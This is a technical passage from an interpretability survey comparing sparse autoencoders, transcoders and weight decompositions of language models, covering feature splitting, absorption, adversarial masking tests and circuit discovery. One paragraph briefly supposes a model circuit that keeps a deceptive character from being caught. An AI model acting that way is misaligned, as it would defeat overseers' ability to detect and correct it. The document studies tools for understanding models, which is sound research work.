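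Cross-layer transcoders can also skip a step of the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this in a toy model of Boolean logic, where a multi-step circuit turns into a sum of one-step circuits. Suppose one layer computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and the next checks whether both are true. Only four of the 16 possible inputs give the answer "true". A cross-layer transcoder can give each of those four its own first-layer latent, which writes both the intermediate results and the final answer. It then needs no latents in the second layer, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

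The shortcut is a problem even though it gives the right answer on every possible input, because it makes a false prediction about interventions. Cutting the connection between the original network's two layers destroys the answer, whereas the transcoder's latents write the answer without using that connection.

Interventions can mislead as well. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which changing activations along one direction changed the model's answer as intended. That direction combined two parts. One tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit therefore changed the answer through a route that the model had not been using.

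### How masking changes attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* records how strongly each latent in one layer affects each latent in a later one. Its entries are derivatives. Researchers usually keep only the entries for latents that are active on the input, which amounts to applying a fixed mask that removes everything inactive. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how much this mask affects the agreement between graphs from different training runs.

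Li trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents, 32 of them active at a time, on two neighboring layers of Pythia-70M. The latents of two runs rarely match one to one, so Li approximated each vector from one run as a combination of a few vectors from the other and used these combinations to translate the graphs. The agreement score is 1 minus the ratio of the translated graph's squared error to the squared size of the graph it should match. For the active latents of one run, the score was 0.85 when the other run's graph kept all its latents and 0.47 when it kept only its own active latents.

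Most of the lost agreement came from dropping latents just below the cutoff. Restoring the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the lost agreement, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%. The cutoff keeps the latent with the 32nd-largest score and drops the one with the 33rd-largest, even if their scores are almost equal. The mask therefore makes two runs look more different than they are. Higher agreement would not show that either graph is faithful, since both runs could share the same mistake.

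The cutoff also matters when researchers intervene. In five pairs of public TopK autoencoders, setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. So a latent can be unaffected by any mask applied directly to it and still become active when a mask is applied upstream. Ordinary attribution graphs don't capture this because they keep the set of active latents fixed. Li corrected the prediction by updating every score and selecting the largest ones again. For one pair, this reduced the median error in the predicted latent values, relative to the size of the true change, from 0.739 to 0.121.

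The updated selection predicted the latents better but the model's behavior worse. Li inserted the predicted values into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.285 with the updated selection, 0.146 with the original selection, and 0.237 when predicting no change. When latents switch on or off, their combined contribution typically changes 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's activation. The dictionary's reconstruction error changes in the opposite direction and cancels the excess, but Li's test held that error fixed, so the cancellation was missing. Adding back the original reconstruction error can therefore affect the result of a masking test, because an upstream mask can change the error along with the latents.

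## Checking for splitting by enlarging the decomposition

A decomposition that splits mechanisms to save on active components will usually split them further when it has more capacity. This suggests a check that needs no masks, so it also works for sparse dictionaries, where masking inactive latents changes nothing. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the decomposition at several sizes, with the same data and penalties.
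2. At each size, count the components still in use, always by the same criterion.
3. Compare L0 and reconstruction error across sizes. If either has changed, adjust the penalties and train again.
4. Match the components of a small decomposition to those of a large one, to see whether several narrow components have replaced a broad one.

Without step 3, the count is hard to interpret. A larger decomposition might keep the same number of components but reconstruct the output less well, or keep more because it captures something new. In a sparse dictionary, L0 also affects what the latents represent. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with the wrong L0 fails to separate the model's features. If two dictionaries differ in both size and L0, either could explain why their latents differ.

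### The weight decomposition stops growing

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their four-layer language model with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the base capacity, or 19,456 to 155,648 subcomponents. All four runs kept about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents in use, roughly a third of the smallest run's capacity and 4% of the largest run's. L0 and reconstruction error also stayed about the same. By contrast, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders used nearly all of their latents whether they had 4k or 32k.

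Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern for every other model they decomposed, including toy models in which the right number of subcomponents is known. In the five-feature toy network, for example, the 2025 stochastic method had 20 subcomponents available for the matrix that maps the features to two dimensions. Five matched the matrix's five columns, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

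Elsewhere, the 2026 paper counts 9,972 live subcomponents in the base run, one of the four runs in this comparison. That higher count includes every subcomponent whose average causal importance is above $10^{-6}$, while the size comparison counts only those that activate at least once per million tokens.

This difference alone can't explain the gap. Causal importance never exceeds 1, so an average above one in a million requires a positive score on more than one token in a million. Every subcomponent that meets the second criterion should therefore meet the first, and the count in the size comparison should be the higher of the two. Perhaps that count ignores small scores or leaves out some matrices. It may cover only the MLPs, since the transcoders replace those. In the model's second layer, 386 of the 848 live subcomponents are in attention matrices, so leaving them out could explain a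 gap of this size.

The exact number matters less than using one criterion throughout. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend ranking subcomponents by average importance, which usually shows a sharp drop between live and dead ones. Counting how often each subcomponent activates is less reliable because many have tiny scores that mean little.

### Why a count might stay flat

A flat count rules out endless splitting, but a fixed amount of splitting could also produce a flat count. Suppose splitting helps until the interference outweighs the benefit of the saved components. Every run with enough capacity would then stop at the same point. The smallest run already had about twice as many subcomponents as the base run keeps, so the comparison may have started beyond that point. The earlier calculation showed that a little splitting adds little interference in high dimensions. Runs with a tenth of the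 base capacity might show whether broad components split before the count levels off.

The optimizer may also fail to use the extra capacity. Bushnaq and colleagues advise starting with no more than about twice as many subcomponents as the network needs. By the higher count, the base run started with four times as many as it kept, and the largest run probably started with about 16 times as many. However, the larger runs reconstructed the output about as well as the smaller ones.

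A more direct test would be to split some subcomponents of a trained decomposition by hand and then continue training. If the pieces merged again or became inactive, the objective would be discouraging the split. If they survived with a lower loss, the flat count would reflect the original training's failure to find a better split.

A decomposition sometimes leaves capacity unused even though it should split. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the read direction and another when it pointed the opposite way. The penalty on causal importance doesn't discourage this, because one subcomponent is necessary in either case. So they added a second penalty, which is higher for one subcomponent that is necessary half of the time than for two that are each necessary a quarter of the time. This penalty rewards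 false splits as well as correct ones, so a flat count is somewhat stronger evidence when training includes it.

Besides capacity, a stronger penalty on causal importance can cause splitting, as it did with the rank-50 matrix described earlier. Comparing sizes at a moderate penalty would have missed that split.

The negative masks that Bushnaq and colleagues later blamed arose because the function that produced the scores had a slope of 0.01 below zero instead of staying at zero. Correcting this removes most of the best-known counterexample, but it does not show that correct masks prevent splitting at every penalty strength. A thorough check would vary the penalty strength as well as the size of the decomposition.

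### Why a count might grow

The growth of the transcoders does not prove splitting either, since a dictionary with 4k latents may be too small for everything the model represents. The case for splitting is stronger because the training objective can reward it even when the data contain nothing to split.

The clearest example is the data set with two features mentioned at the start. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) generate each data point by choosing $\mu$ or $-\mu$ with equal probability and adding Gaussian noise in 100 dimensions. A natural dictionary has two latents, one for each mean. But a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents has a lower total loss than the best two-latent one for every sparsity penalty $\lambda$ up to about 7. Two latents can reproduce the means, but the noise has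 an average squared length of 100, and 1,000 latents can capture some of it. A lower loss at a larger size therefore does not show that the extra latents correspond to features.

Makelov and colleagues also studied dictionaries for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Shi and colleagues report that these dictionaries spread one binary property of the names' positions over at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts, and these sets mostly did not overlap and had no obvious meaning.

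Several kinds of sparsity constraint can favor splitting. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that, with an L1 penalty, adding another direction inside a multidimensional feature can lower the loss. *C²R* (2026) explains that, with a TopK constraint, using one latent for a mixture of two features frees one of the $k$ active latents to represent something else.

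Absorption has a similar cause. *A is for Absorption* (2024) derives it for a parent feature and a child feature that occurs only when the parent does. Let their directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ be perpendicular and of length 1. When both features are present, the activation is $w_1+w_2$. A dictionary with one latent for each feature uses two latents with a value of 1. But the child's latent can instead write $w_2+\delta w_1$, where $\delta$ is the share of the parent's contribution that it takes over, and the parent's latent then needs a value of only $1-\delta$. The reconstruction stays exact, while the expected L1 penalty is

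$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert_1=p_{10}+(2-\delta)\,p_{11},$$

where $p_{10}$ is the probability that only the parent is present and $p_{11}$ the probability that both are. The penalty is lowest at $\delta=1$, where the parent's latent is silent whenever the child is present. Requiring write vectors of length 1 does not remove the incentive. The child's latent then needs a value of $\sqrt2$, which is still less than 2.

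In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the same study found a latent that was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" supplied the missing information. Removing that latent lowered the score of the correct first letter, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6. No other latent had an effect larger than 0.5. Average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with the dictionary's width and sparsity. Shi and colleagues point out that these rates depend on three hand-set thresholds and cover only first-letter spelling.

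Larger dictionaries also capture new information. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace similar existing latents. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Adding all the latents without a close counterpart lowered the mean squared error by about 10%.

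But the larger dictionary's latents were not basic units either. Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 write vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary. With about four latents active per vector, it explained 55% of the vectors' variance, so many of the original latents were partly combinations of a smaller set. The researchers conclude that sparse autoencoders may not find *canonical* units (a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further) at any size. But this analysis looked only at write vectors and doesn't show which units the language model uses.

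Newer evidence is more favorable to dictionaries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a larger dictionary with suitable sparsity recovers more of the model's features, starting with the most common ones, so the count should grow even without splitting. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. In some hierarchies, such as geography and species, a parent feature became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then returned at larger sizes. These results don't rule out splitting, because a broad latent can persist while narrower versions of it appear alongside it.

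Some splitting may also reflect distinctions that the network makes. For instance, a latent for base64 text can split into separate latents for digits and letters. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning can't avoid splitting such hierarchies, so the split is not evidence that the network lacks the broader feature. Researchers would have to change the narrower features separately and observe the effects to find out whether the network uses them. Shi and colleagues found no study that established separate roles for the ten position latents in GPT-2. In a weight decomposition, masking does part of this test, because pieces that interfere with one another should fail it.

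### Matching components across sizes

Bushnaq and colleagues compared write vectors across sizes to check whether the transcoders were splitting features or finding new ones. They counted two components as a match if the cosine similarity of their write vectors was above 0.5 (an angle of less than 60°). If a component had more than one match in the other decomposition, they counted that as evidence of a split.

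In the 4k per-layer transcoders, 57.0% of latents had more than one match at 32k, while only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest weight decomposition had more than one match in the largest. Both comparisons span an eightfold increase in capacity, and the pattern was similar for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7.

This supports the claim that the transcoders split features, but it doesn't show how much of their growth comes from splitting, because the percentage describes the small dictionary, not the latents added in the large one. The percentage can also include false matches, since two latents that raise the probability of the same word in unrelated contexts have similar write vectors even if neither is a piece of the other.

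The test can also miss splits. For the weight decomposition, it covers only the second matrix of each MLP, which is 4 of the 24 decomposed matrices. Even in the matrices it covers, it can miss splits that change the write vectors. If a subcomponent breaks into $n$ pieces whose write vectors are perpendicular, equally long, and add up to the original write vector, each has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt n$ with the original. With four or more pieces, none exceeds 0.5, so the test finds no match.

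Comparing whole subcomponents would avoid false matches between components that only write in the same direction. The cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their write and read vectors:

$$\cos(UV^\top,\,U'V'^\top)=\cos(U,U')\,\cos(V,V').$$

This measure also avoids a problem with signs. Reversing the direction of both vectors of a subcomponent leaves the matrix unchanged but reverses the sign of any comparison based on the write vector alone. Such a comparison must use absolute values, or it will miss about half of the matches.

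Absorption is a reason to also compare the inputs on which components are active. In the example with two features, the parent's latent stops activating on some inputs but its write vector stays the same, so matching write vectors alone would suggest that the latent had not changed. The child's new write vector, $w_1+w_2$, has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent's, so the test would count it as a second match.

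### Agreement across random seeds

If most subcomponents have no close match even in a second run of the same size, few can have several matches at another size. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how closely components match between runs by training each method five times with different random seeds. They found each component's highest cosine similarity to any component in another run, then averaged these values.

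| What is compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Subcomponent write vectors | 0.48 |
| Subcomponent read vectors | 0.52 |
| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Subcomponents grouped into full components | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained to match each MLP | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained to match each MLP | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on final predictions | 0.35 |

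Before training, the subcomponent vectors have an average best similarity of only about 0.13, so the trained runs have something in common. But the 0.48 for write vectors is just below the threshold of the matching test. The 2.7% may therefore be low because subcomponents differ from run to run, whether or not they split. The 57.0% comes from transcoders trained to match each MLP, whose latents recur across runs much more reliably. Transcoders trained on final predictions would be a fairer comparison, since they agree about as poorly as the subcomponents do. Each comparison between sizes also needs a baseline from two runs of the same size.

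Low agreement doesn't prove that a decomposition is wrong. Any set of perpendicular directions that spans the space gives an equally good decomposition of an identity matrix. In 50 dimensions, two such sets chosen at random would have an average best similarity of only about 0.35, even though both are correct. The full components should still agree, because the subcomponents in each set add up to the same matrix. But in the language model, grouping subcomponents raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. Either the grouping is unreliable or the runs differ in more than their choice of directions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many decompositions may be equally faithful, and they consider faithfulness more important than agreement.

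High agreement between runs does not rule out absorbed or memorized latents, because every run uses the same objective and may learn the same ones. The objective also affects how well runs agree, as the drop from 0.81 to 0.44 for per-layer transcoders shows. Agreement can also come from shared initial values. Shi and colleagues describe one type of dictionary that seemed unusually stable for this reason, and its advantage disappeared when runs started from independent values.

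Agreement between seeds also doesn't guarantee agreement between sizes. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents with different seeds, and 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. But their other experiments showed that the latents change with dictionary size.

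## Reading whole-model scores and deciding how strict the adversary should be

A decomposition can keep the same number of components at every size and still reproduce the model badly. To check for this, researchers mask the whole model at once and measure its predictions. The most detailed scores come from the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 205 are in use at a typical position, or eight to nine per matrix. They did not decompose the embedding matrix, which converts tokens to vectors and back. It holds more than half of the model's 67 million parameters, so the "whole-model" scores cover the other 28 million.

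### One loss for each mask

| Mask | Cross-entropy loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Unmasked, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Stochastic masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Rounded, keeping scores above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Rounded, keeping scores above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Causal-importance mask | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Rounded, keeping scores above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

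All of these masks also remove the remainder component.

The causal-importance mask keeps every subcomponent that the decomposition marks as needed, but it still raises the loss by 0.28 over the original model's. This lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 24%. Random masks keep the same subcomponents and add random amounts of the others, yet they raise the loss by only 0.13, which lowers the probability by about 12%.

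The loss is probably lower under random masks than under the causal-importance mask because many subcomponents with a score of 0 still help a little. A random mask leaves each of them half present on average, so only half of this help is lost. The random-mask loss of 2.84 fits this explanation, since it is close to 2.855, the midpoint between the unmasked loss and the loss under the causal-importance mask. Training also favors random masks, because it used them and left out the causal-importance mask. A good score under random masks therefore partly reflects how much of the original model is still present.

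Using rounded masks to drop the subcomponents with scores up to 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.01, although L0 counts them as in use. These small scores also make subcomponents harder to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several excerpts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model did much better when they ignored scores below 0.1.

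The loss understates how much the predictions change. Random masks on a random subset of the matrices give a KL divergence of 0.24, almost twice the rise in loss when random masks cover every matrix. If real text followed the original model's probabilities exactly, the KL divergence and the rise in loss would be equal for any given mask. Real text doesn't, so some changes make the actual next token more likely, which offsets part of the rise in loss.

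### Loss as a share of training compute

A rise of 0.28 is hard to judge by itself. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* proposed reporting the share of the original's pretraining compute that would be enough to train a model with the same loss. Bushnaq and colleagues read this share off their model's training curve. Under the causal-importance mask, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 9.4% of its training, or around step 9,400 of 100,000.

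The share of pretraining compute recovered falls quickly as the error grows, because training has diminishing returns. The last 18% of the compute lowered the loss by only about 0.01, so an error of 0.01 lowers the share by 18 percentage points. An older measure is much more lenient. Setting the activations to zero damages the model, and the older measure is the percentage of that damage the decomposition avoids. A sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents, inserted at one layer of GPT-4, scores 98.2% on this measure but recovers only 10% of the pretraining compute.

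Bushnaq and colleagues report that their decomposition recovers 8–27% of the training compute for a whole model, compared with 10% for a single layer of GPT-4, but caution that this comparison assumes similarly efficient training. They trained their model on about 52 billion tokens, almost 800 per parameter, while a common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20. Its training curve is therefore very flat at the end, so even a small increase in loss greatly lowers the share of compute recovered. The learning rate raises the share because it was still high early in the run. A short run that lowered it fully would probably have reached a loss of 2.99 with less than 9.4% of the compute. The share is more useful for comparing masks or decompositions of the same model.

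### What a longer search finds

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran the gradient search for damaging masks on 128 texts, with different numbers of steps.

| Search steps | KL divergence | Relative to uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 1.35 | 0.17 |
| 80 | 3.84 | 0.47 |
| 160 | 25.3 | 3.1 |
| 320 | 40.2 | 5.0 |

The last column compares each result with a uniform model, which gives all 50,277 tokens the same probability. The uniform model's divergence from the original model is $\ln 50{,}277$ minus the average entropy of the original's predictions. If the original is well calibrated, that entropy is close to its loss of 2.71, so the uniform model's divergence is about 8.1.

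After 20 steps, the masked model still writes text that is not complete nonsense. After 160 steps, it does worse than uniform guessing, so it is confidently predicting wrong tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues report a divergence of 67.2 when they set all 24 matrices to zero, probably because the model then mostly repeats the current token. Zero ablation is a lenient baseline here too, since even the 80-step mask would count as recovering 94% when measured against it.

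All of these masks stay within the permitted limits, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents wrecks the output. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to 160 steps or more, and that it is less robust than they would like. The 20-step score does not estimate the worst case, since the damage was still growing at 320 steps. A decomposition with a better 20-step score might be more robust, or its damaging masks might just take longer to find.

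They nevertheless argue that complete robustness would be undesirable. If they are right, a failure at 320 steps does not by itself refute the decomposition, and researchers have to decide how much robustness to require.

### Merging explanations of single inputs

The main argument for demanding robustness is that researchers want to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model. Let $S_1$ be the subcomponents needed on input $x_1$ and $S_2$ those needed on $x_2$. Let $f(x\mid S)$ be the output on $x$ when only the subcomponents in $S$ are switched on. The two explanations can be merged if

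$$f(x_1\mid S_1)\approx f(x_1\mid S_1\cup S_2)\quad\text{and}\quad f(x_2\mid S_2)\approx f(x_2\mid S_1\cup S_2).$$

This follows if each subcomponent is either fully needed or unneeded and the scores are valid. Any subcomponent in $S_2$ but not in $S_1$ has a score of 0 on $x_1$, so one of the permitted masks keeps it whole and removes everything else that $x_1$ doesn't need.

The split mechanism in the plane fails this condition, because switching on $P_1$ as well as $P_0$ gives the wrong output on $x_0$. Explaining a thousand inputs in this way would produce a thousand separate facts without explaining the mechanism.

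However, merging requires much less than complete robustness. The union contains subcomponents that other inputs need, and nobody chose them to do damage on $x_1$. A direct test would draw groups of 2, 10 or 100 inputs, switch on every subcomponent that any input in the group needs, and measure the KL divergence on each input. Moderately large groups would be the most informative, because a very large union contains almost every live subcomponent and so approaches the unmasked model, which has a loss of only 2.72. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for merging, mainly because nobody knows how much robustness merging needs.

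### Noise from idle circuits

Requiring a decomposition to be robust to every permitted mask would rule out some that seem correct. In theoretical models of superposition, a network can contain more circuits than neurons and use only a few of them on each input. The unused circuits still add small errors, which mostly cancel out.

For a larger version of the earlier example with small, cancelling effects, suppose 10,000 idle circuits each change a token's raw score by either +0.001 or −0.001, in equal numbers. With all of them present, the total is zero. Under random masks, it is typically off by

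$$0.001\times\sqrt{10{,}000/12}\approx 0.03,$$

while an adversary with a free choice of masks can bring it to 5 by keeping only the 5,000 circuits that raise the score.

In general, $n$ circuits of size $a$ produce a typical error of $a\sqrt{n/12}$ and a worst-case error of $na/2$. The worst case is $\sqrt{3n}$ times the typical error, or about 173 times in this example. This ratio depends only on the number of circuits, so it is likely to be higher in larger models.

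To pass the adversarial test, the decomposition would have to count most of the idle circuits as needed. If the largest acceptable error were 0.1, at most 200 circuits could keep a score of 0 and the other 9,800 would need a score of 1, so the explanation would list almost everything in the network. Merging works well without counting these circuits as needed. Switching on 200 idle circuits at random changes the token's score by about 0.014, and switching on a random half of them changes it by about 0.05. A useful test should therefore accept idle circuits and reject the split mechanism, but a completely free adversary rejects both.

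Trained models contain many small contributions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) writes out the connections between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs in a one-layer model. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. This pruning removed one fixed set of connections, so it doesn't show how much an adversary could raise the loss by choosing which of them to remove.

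The effects of the connections from "IN" ranged over ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between connections that matter and connections that don't. Any line between needed and unneeded parts is therefore partly a choice. Bushnaq and colleagues accept this, saying that idle circuits really are slightly involved in the output, so leaving them out makes an explanation much shorter but only mostly faithful. They suggest that a future scoring network could predict a cutoff for each subcomponent. One decomposition could then provide short, rough explanations or longer, more accurate ones.

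### Sharing one mask across many inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate with one set of sources for the whole batch because they want the adversary to find systematic faults, where one choice of masks changes the output on many inputs.

They give the example of an edit that erases a model's knowledge of biology by removing subcomponents needed only on biology texts. On other texts, the edited model should behave as before. The set of removed subcomponents is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated input, and if it did, only the model's behavior on that input would change. A systematic fault, however, could make the same edit change the model's behavior on many unrelated texts.

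Sharing works well in the idle-circuit example if each circuit's sign varies independently from one position to the next. The adversary can then keep each circuit that raises the score at more positions than it lowers it. Across $N$ positions, this raises the score by an average of about

$$\frac{0.001\times 10{,}000}{\sqrt{2\pi N}}\approx\frac{4}{\sqrt N}.$$

This is 0.35 with 128 positions and 0.016 with all 65,536 positions in the batch of 128 texts. The second value is less than the typical error under random masks.

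But the search that reached a KL divergence of 40 also used shared masks, so independent noise of this kind can't explain the result. Some components or scores may simply be wrong. Errors may also grow from layer to layer, because the scoring network receives the original model's activations, without the changes the masks make to them. Or the noise may be slightly biased. If each circuit pushes the score in one particular direction 60% of the time, the adversary can keep the 5,000 that usually raise it. This raises the score by 1 on average, however many inputs share the mask. By Bushnaq and colleagues' standard, such a bias counts as a systematic fault, even though each contribution is still tiny.

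Sharing also makes the result depend on batch size, since a larger batch leaves less noise to exploit. It can also hide faults that affect few inputs. If a mechanism is used at only one of the 65,536 positions, a KL divergence of 10 there adds just 0.00015 to the average, which gives the search little signal for finding the fault.

Training doesn't follow the same rule, since its persistent sources differ between texts and positions. Bushnaq and colleagues would ideally use one set of sources for the entire data set, but they think this would take too much compute during training.

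### Testing only realistic ablations

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which subcomponents people would realistically remove to understand or edit a model, and what data they would use to study the result. If these ablations are unlikely to cause a failure, failures under other ablations may not matter. For the biology edit, one could remove the subcomponents needed on biology texts and measure the KL divergence on recipes, legal texts and computer code.

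People must predict how they will use the decomposition, and a set of ablations that covers today's uses may miss a later one. Researchers also often choose masks with an optimizer, for instance when they look for the smallest circuit behind a single prediction. The optimizer may find a mask that nobody would have picked by hand.

Edits can also make changes that masking cannot. In their only editing experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues changed the write vector of one subcomponent so that the model would complete emoticons with "o". No mask between 0 and 1 produces this change, so no masking test covers it. They compared the edit with trained low-rank corrections to the same matrix. A correction trained on 947 examples achieved the change with fewer side effects than the manual edit. One trained on only 10 did better near the emoticons but worse on text in general.

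It is also unclear whether training for robustness is worthwhile in larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one matrix in each of three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their method uses a sparse dictionary to switch subcomponents on and off, and trains the subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's own output. They tried adding the masking losses of Bushnaq and colleagues, but the effects were mixed or negative, so they left the losses out.

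They also ran the adversarial method itself on Google's Gemma-2-2B. A language model asked to pick the odd excerpt out of five was right 20% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 62% for their own method. These results come from the developers of a competing method. The comparison measures how easily a judge can recognize what a component responds to, but an easily recognized component can still interfere on inputs where it counts as unneeded.

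### Masking single subcomponents or whole groups

Masking subcomponents separately is a stricter test than giving them a shared mask, as the cancelling pair showed. With two subcomponents, separate masks let the adversary choose any point in a square, while a shared mask restricts it to the diagonal.

Suppose one sorts the 10,000 idle circuits into 1,000 random groups of ten and gives each group a single mask. Most of the contributions within a group cancel, leaving each group with a total of about 0.0025, positive or negative. By keeping only the groups with positive totals, the adversary can raise the score by about 1.2 instead of 5. The typical error under random masks stays at 0.03. Grouping therefore makes it harder for the adversary to exploit noise without changing the average score.

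Too much grouping makes the test meaningless. Bushnaq and colleagues count a group as needed if any member is needed, so the adversary can rarely mask a large group. If the whole network is one group, the adversary can never mask it.

Their grouping method is also too unreliable to base the test on. They did not tune it carefully, and it can miss mechanisms whose parts work at different positions, such as a query and the key it matches, because it considers only which subcomponents are needed at the same position. If masking subcomponents separately turns out to be a problem, they suggest forming the groups during training and using them to choose the masks.

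### Components that matter on almost every token

Another objection is that the method relies on each component mattering on only a few tokens, while some of the circuits researchers most want to understand may be active much more often. A circuit that steers a text towards some outcome, or keeps a deceptive character from being caught, might be active fairly rarely on the pretraining data. But if it drives the model's behavior after later training, it could be active on a large share of tokens.

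The method can find components that matter on almost every token. In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to the previous token and other recent ones. The query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%.

Masking tests provide little evidence about such a pair, though, because they cannot remove any part of a subcomponent with a score of 1. In a text of 512 tokens, even an adversary can fully remove the query subcomponent at only about 17 positions and the key subcomponent at about one.

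Frequent use also makes it harder to tell circuits apart. Suppose two rank-one circuits in the same matrix are each needed on a share $p$ of tokens, independently of each other. A decomposition that separates them needs $2p$ subcomponents per token on average. One that mixes them into two different subcomponents with the same sum generally needs both whenever either circuit is in use, or $2(2p-p^2)$ on average. Separating them therefore reduces the count by

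$$1-\frac{2p}{2(2p-p^2)}=\frac{1-p}{2-p}.$$

Separating the two circuits reduces the penalty by 47% if each is needed on 10% of tokens. At 90%, the reduction is only 9%, so the pressure to separate them during training is much weaker. If both circuits are needed on every token, there is no reduction. Every mask then leaves both whole, so neither the penalty nor the masking tests can distinguish the correct pair from a mixture.

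Researchers can still test such components by removing them where they are needed and checking whether the expected behavior disappears. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply. Removing most of the other query subcomponents in that layer barely changed the average attention.

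## Testing the small circuit found for a single prediction

Even a short sentence involves several hundred subcomponents of the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Many of them help predict words other than the one a researcher wants to explain. To find the few behind a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues freeze the subcomponents and look for new causal-importance scores for one prompt, position and predicted token. The subcomponents whose scores stay above zero form a circuit for that prediction.

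The search starts from the scores that the trained scoring network gives on the prompt. Subcomponents with a score of 0 keep it, and the optimizer adjusts the other scores $\tilde g$ to minimize

$$-\ln q(y)+\lambda\,P(\tilde g),$$

where $q(y)$ is the probability that the masked model gives to the chosen token $y$, and $P$ is the same penalty on high scores as in training. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favors small circuits.

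Bushnaq and colleagues ran this search in two ways. The first uses only the causal-importance mask, which removes everything outside the circuit. The second uses random and adversarial masks in equal parts, with an adversary that takes four gradient steps. Because there is only one prompt, the adversary can't share its sources across many inputs, and it could exploit noise from idle circuits. It therefore controls only the subcomponents that the scoring network marked as needed on this prompt, and the others get random masks.

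The second version is necessary because false solutions are still possible, even though the subcomponents are fixed and only a few hundred scores can change. These limits leave much less room for a false solution than training a decomposition does.

### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability of the chosen word when only the circuit has protected masks. The last row is for "The prince lost his crown", where the original model gives "his" a probability of 0.512.

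| Circuit | Subcomponents | Causal-importance mask | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", found without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "her", found with an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his", found with an adversary | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

An adversary can leave everything in place, which roughly restores the original model, so even a perfect circuit should score no more than about 0.586 under adversarial masks. The 150-component circuit reaches about three quarters of the possible score, as does the circuit for "his". The six-component circuit scores below 0.0005. Training on random masks alone produced a circuit of 14 subcomponents that also scored below 0.0005.

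The circuits differ in size partly because the penalty $\lambda$ was 1.0 for the six-component circuit and 0.09 for the 150-component one. A weaker penalty leaves more subcomponents in.

The six subcomponents form two pathways. In one, two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess". A value subcomponent in the last attention layer reads the result, and an output subcomponent in the same layer writes it at "lost", where it raises the probability of "her". In the other pathway, two subcomponents in the third layer's MLP respond to the verb "lost" and raise the probability of pronouns that could follow it.

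Both pathways are real parts of the model's computation. They almost exactly match the most strongly attributed subcomponents in the top two pathways of the large circuit. Removing the attention output subcomponent from the original model also changes its top prediction to "his".

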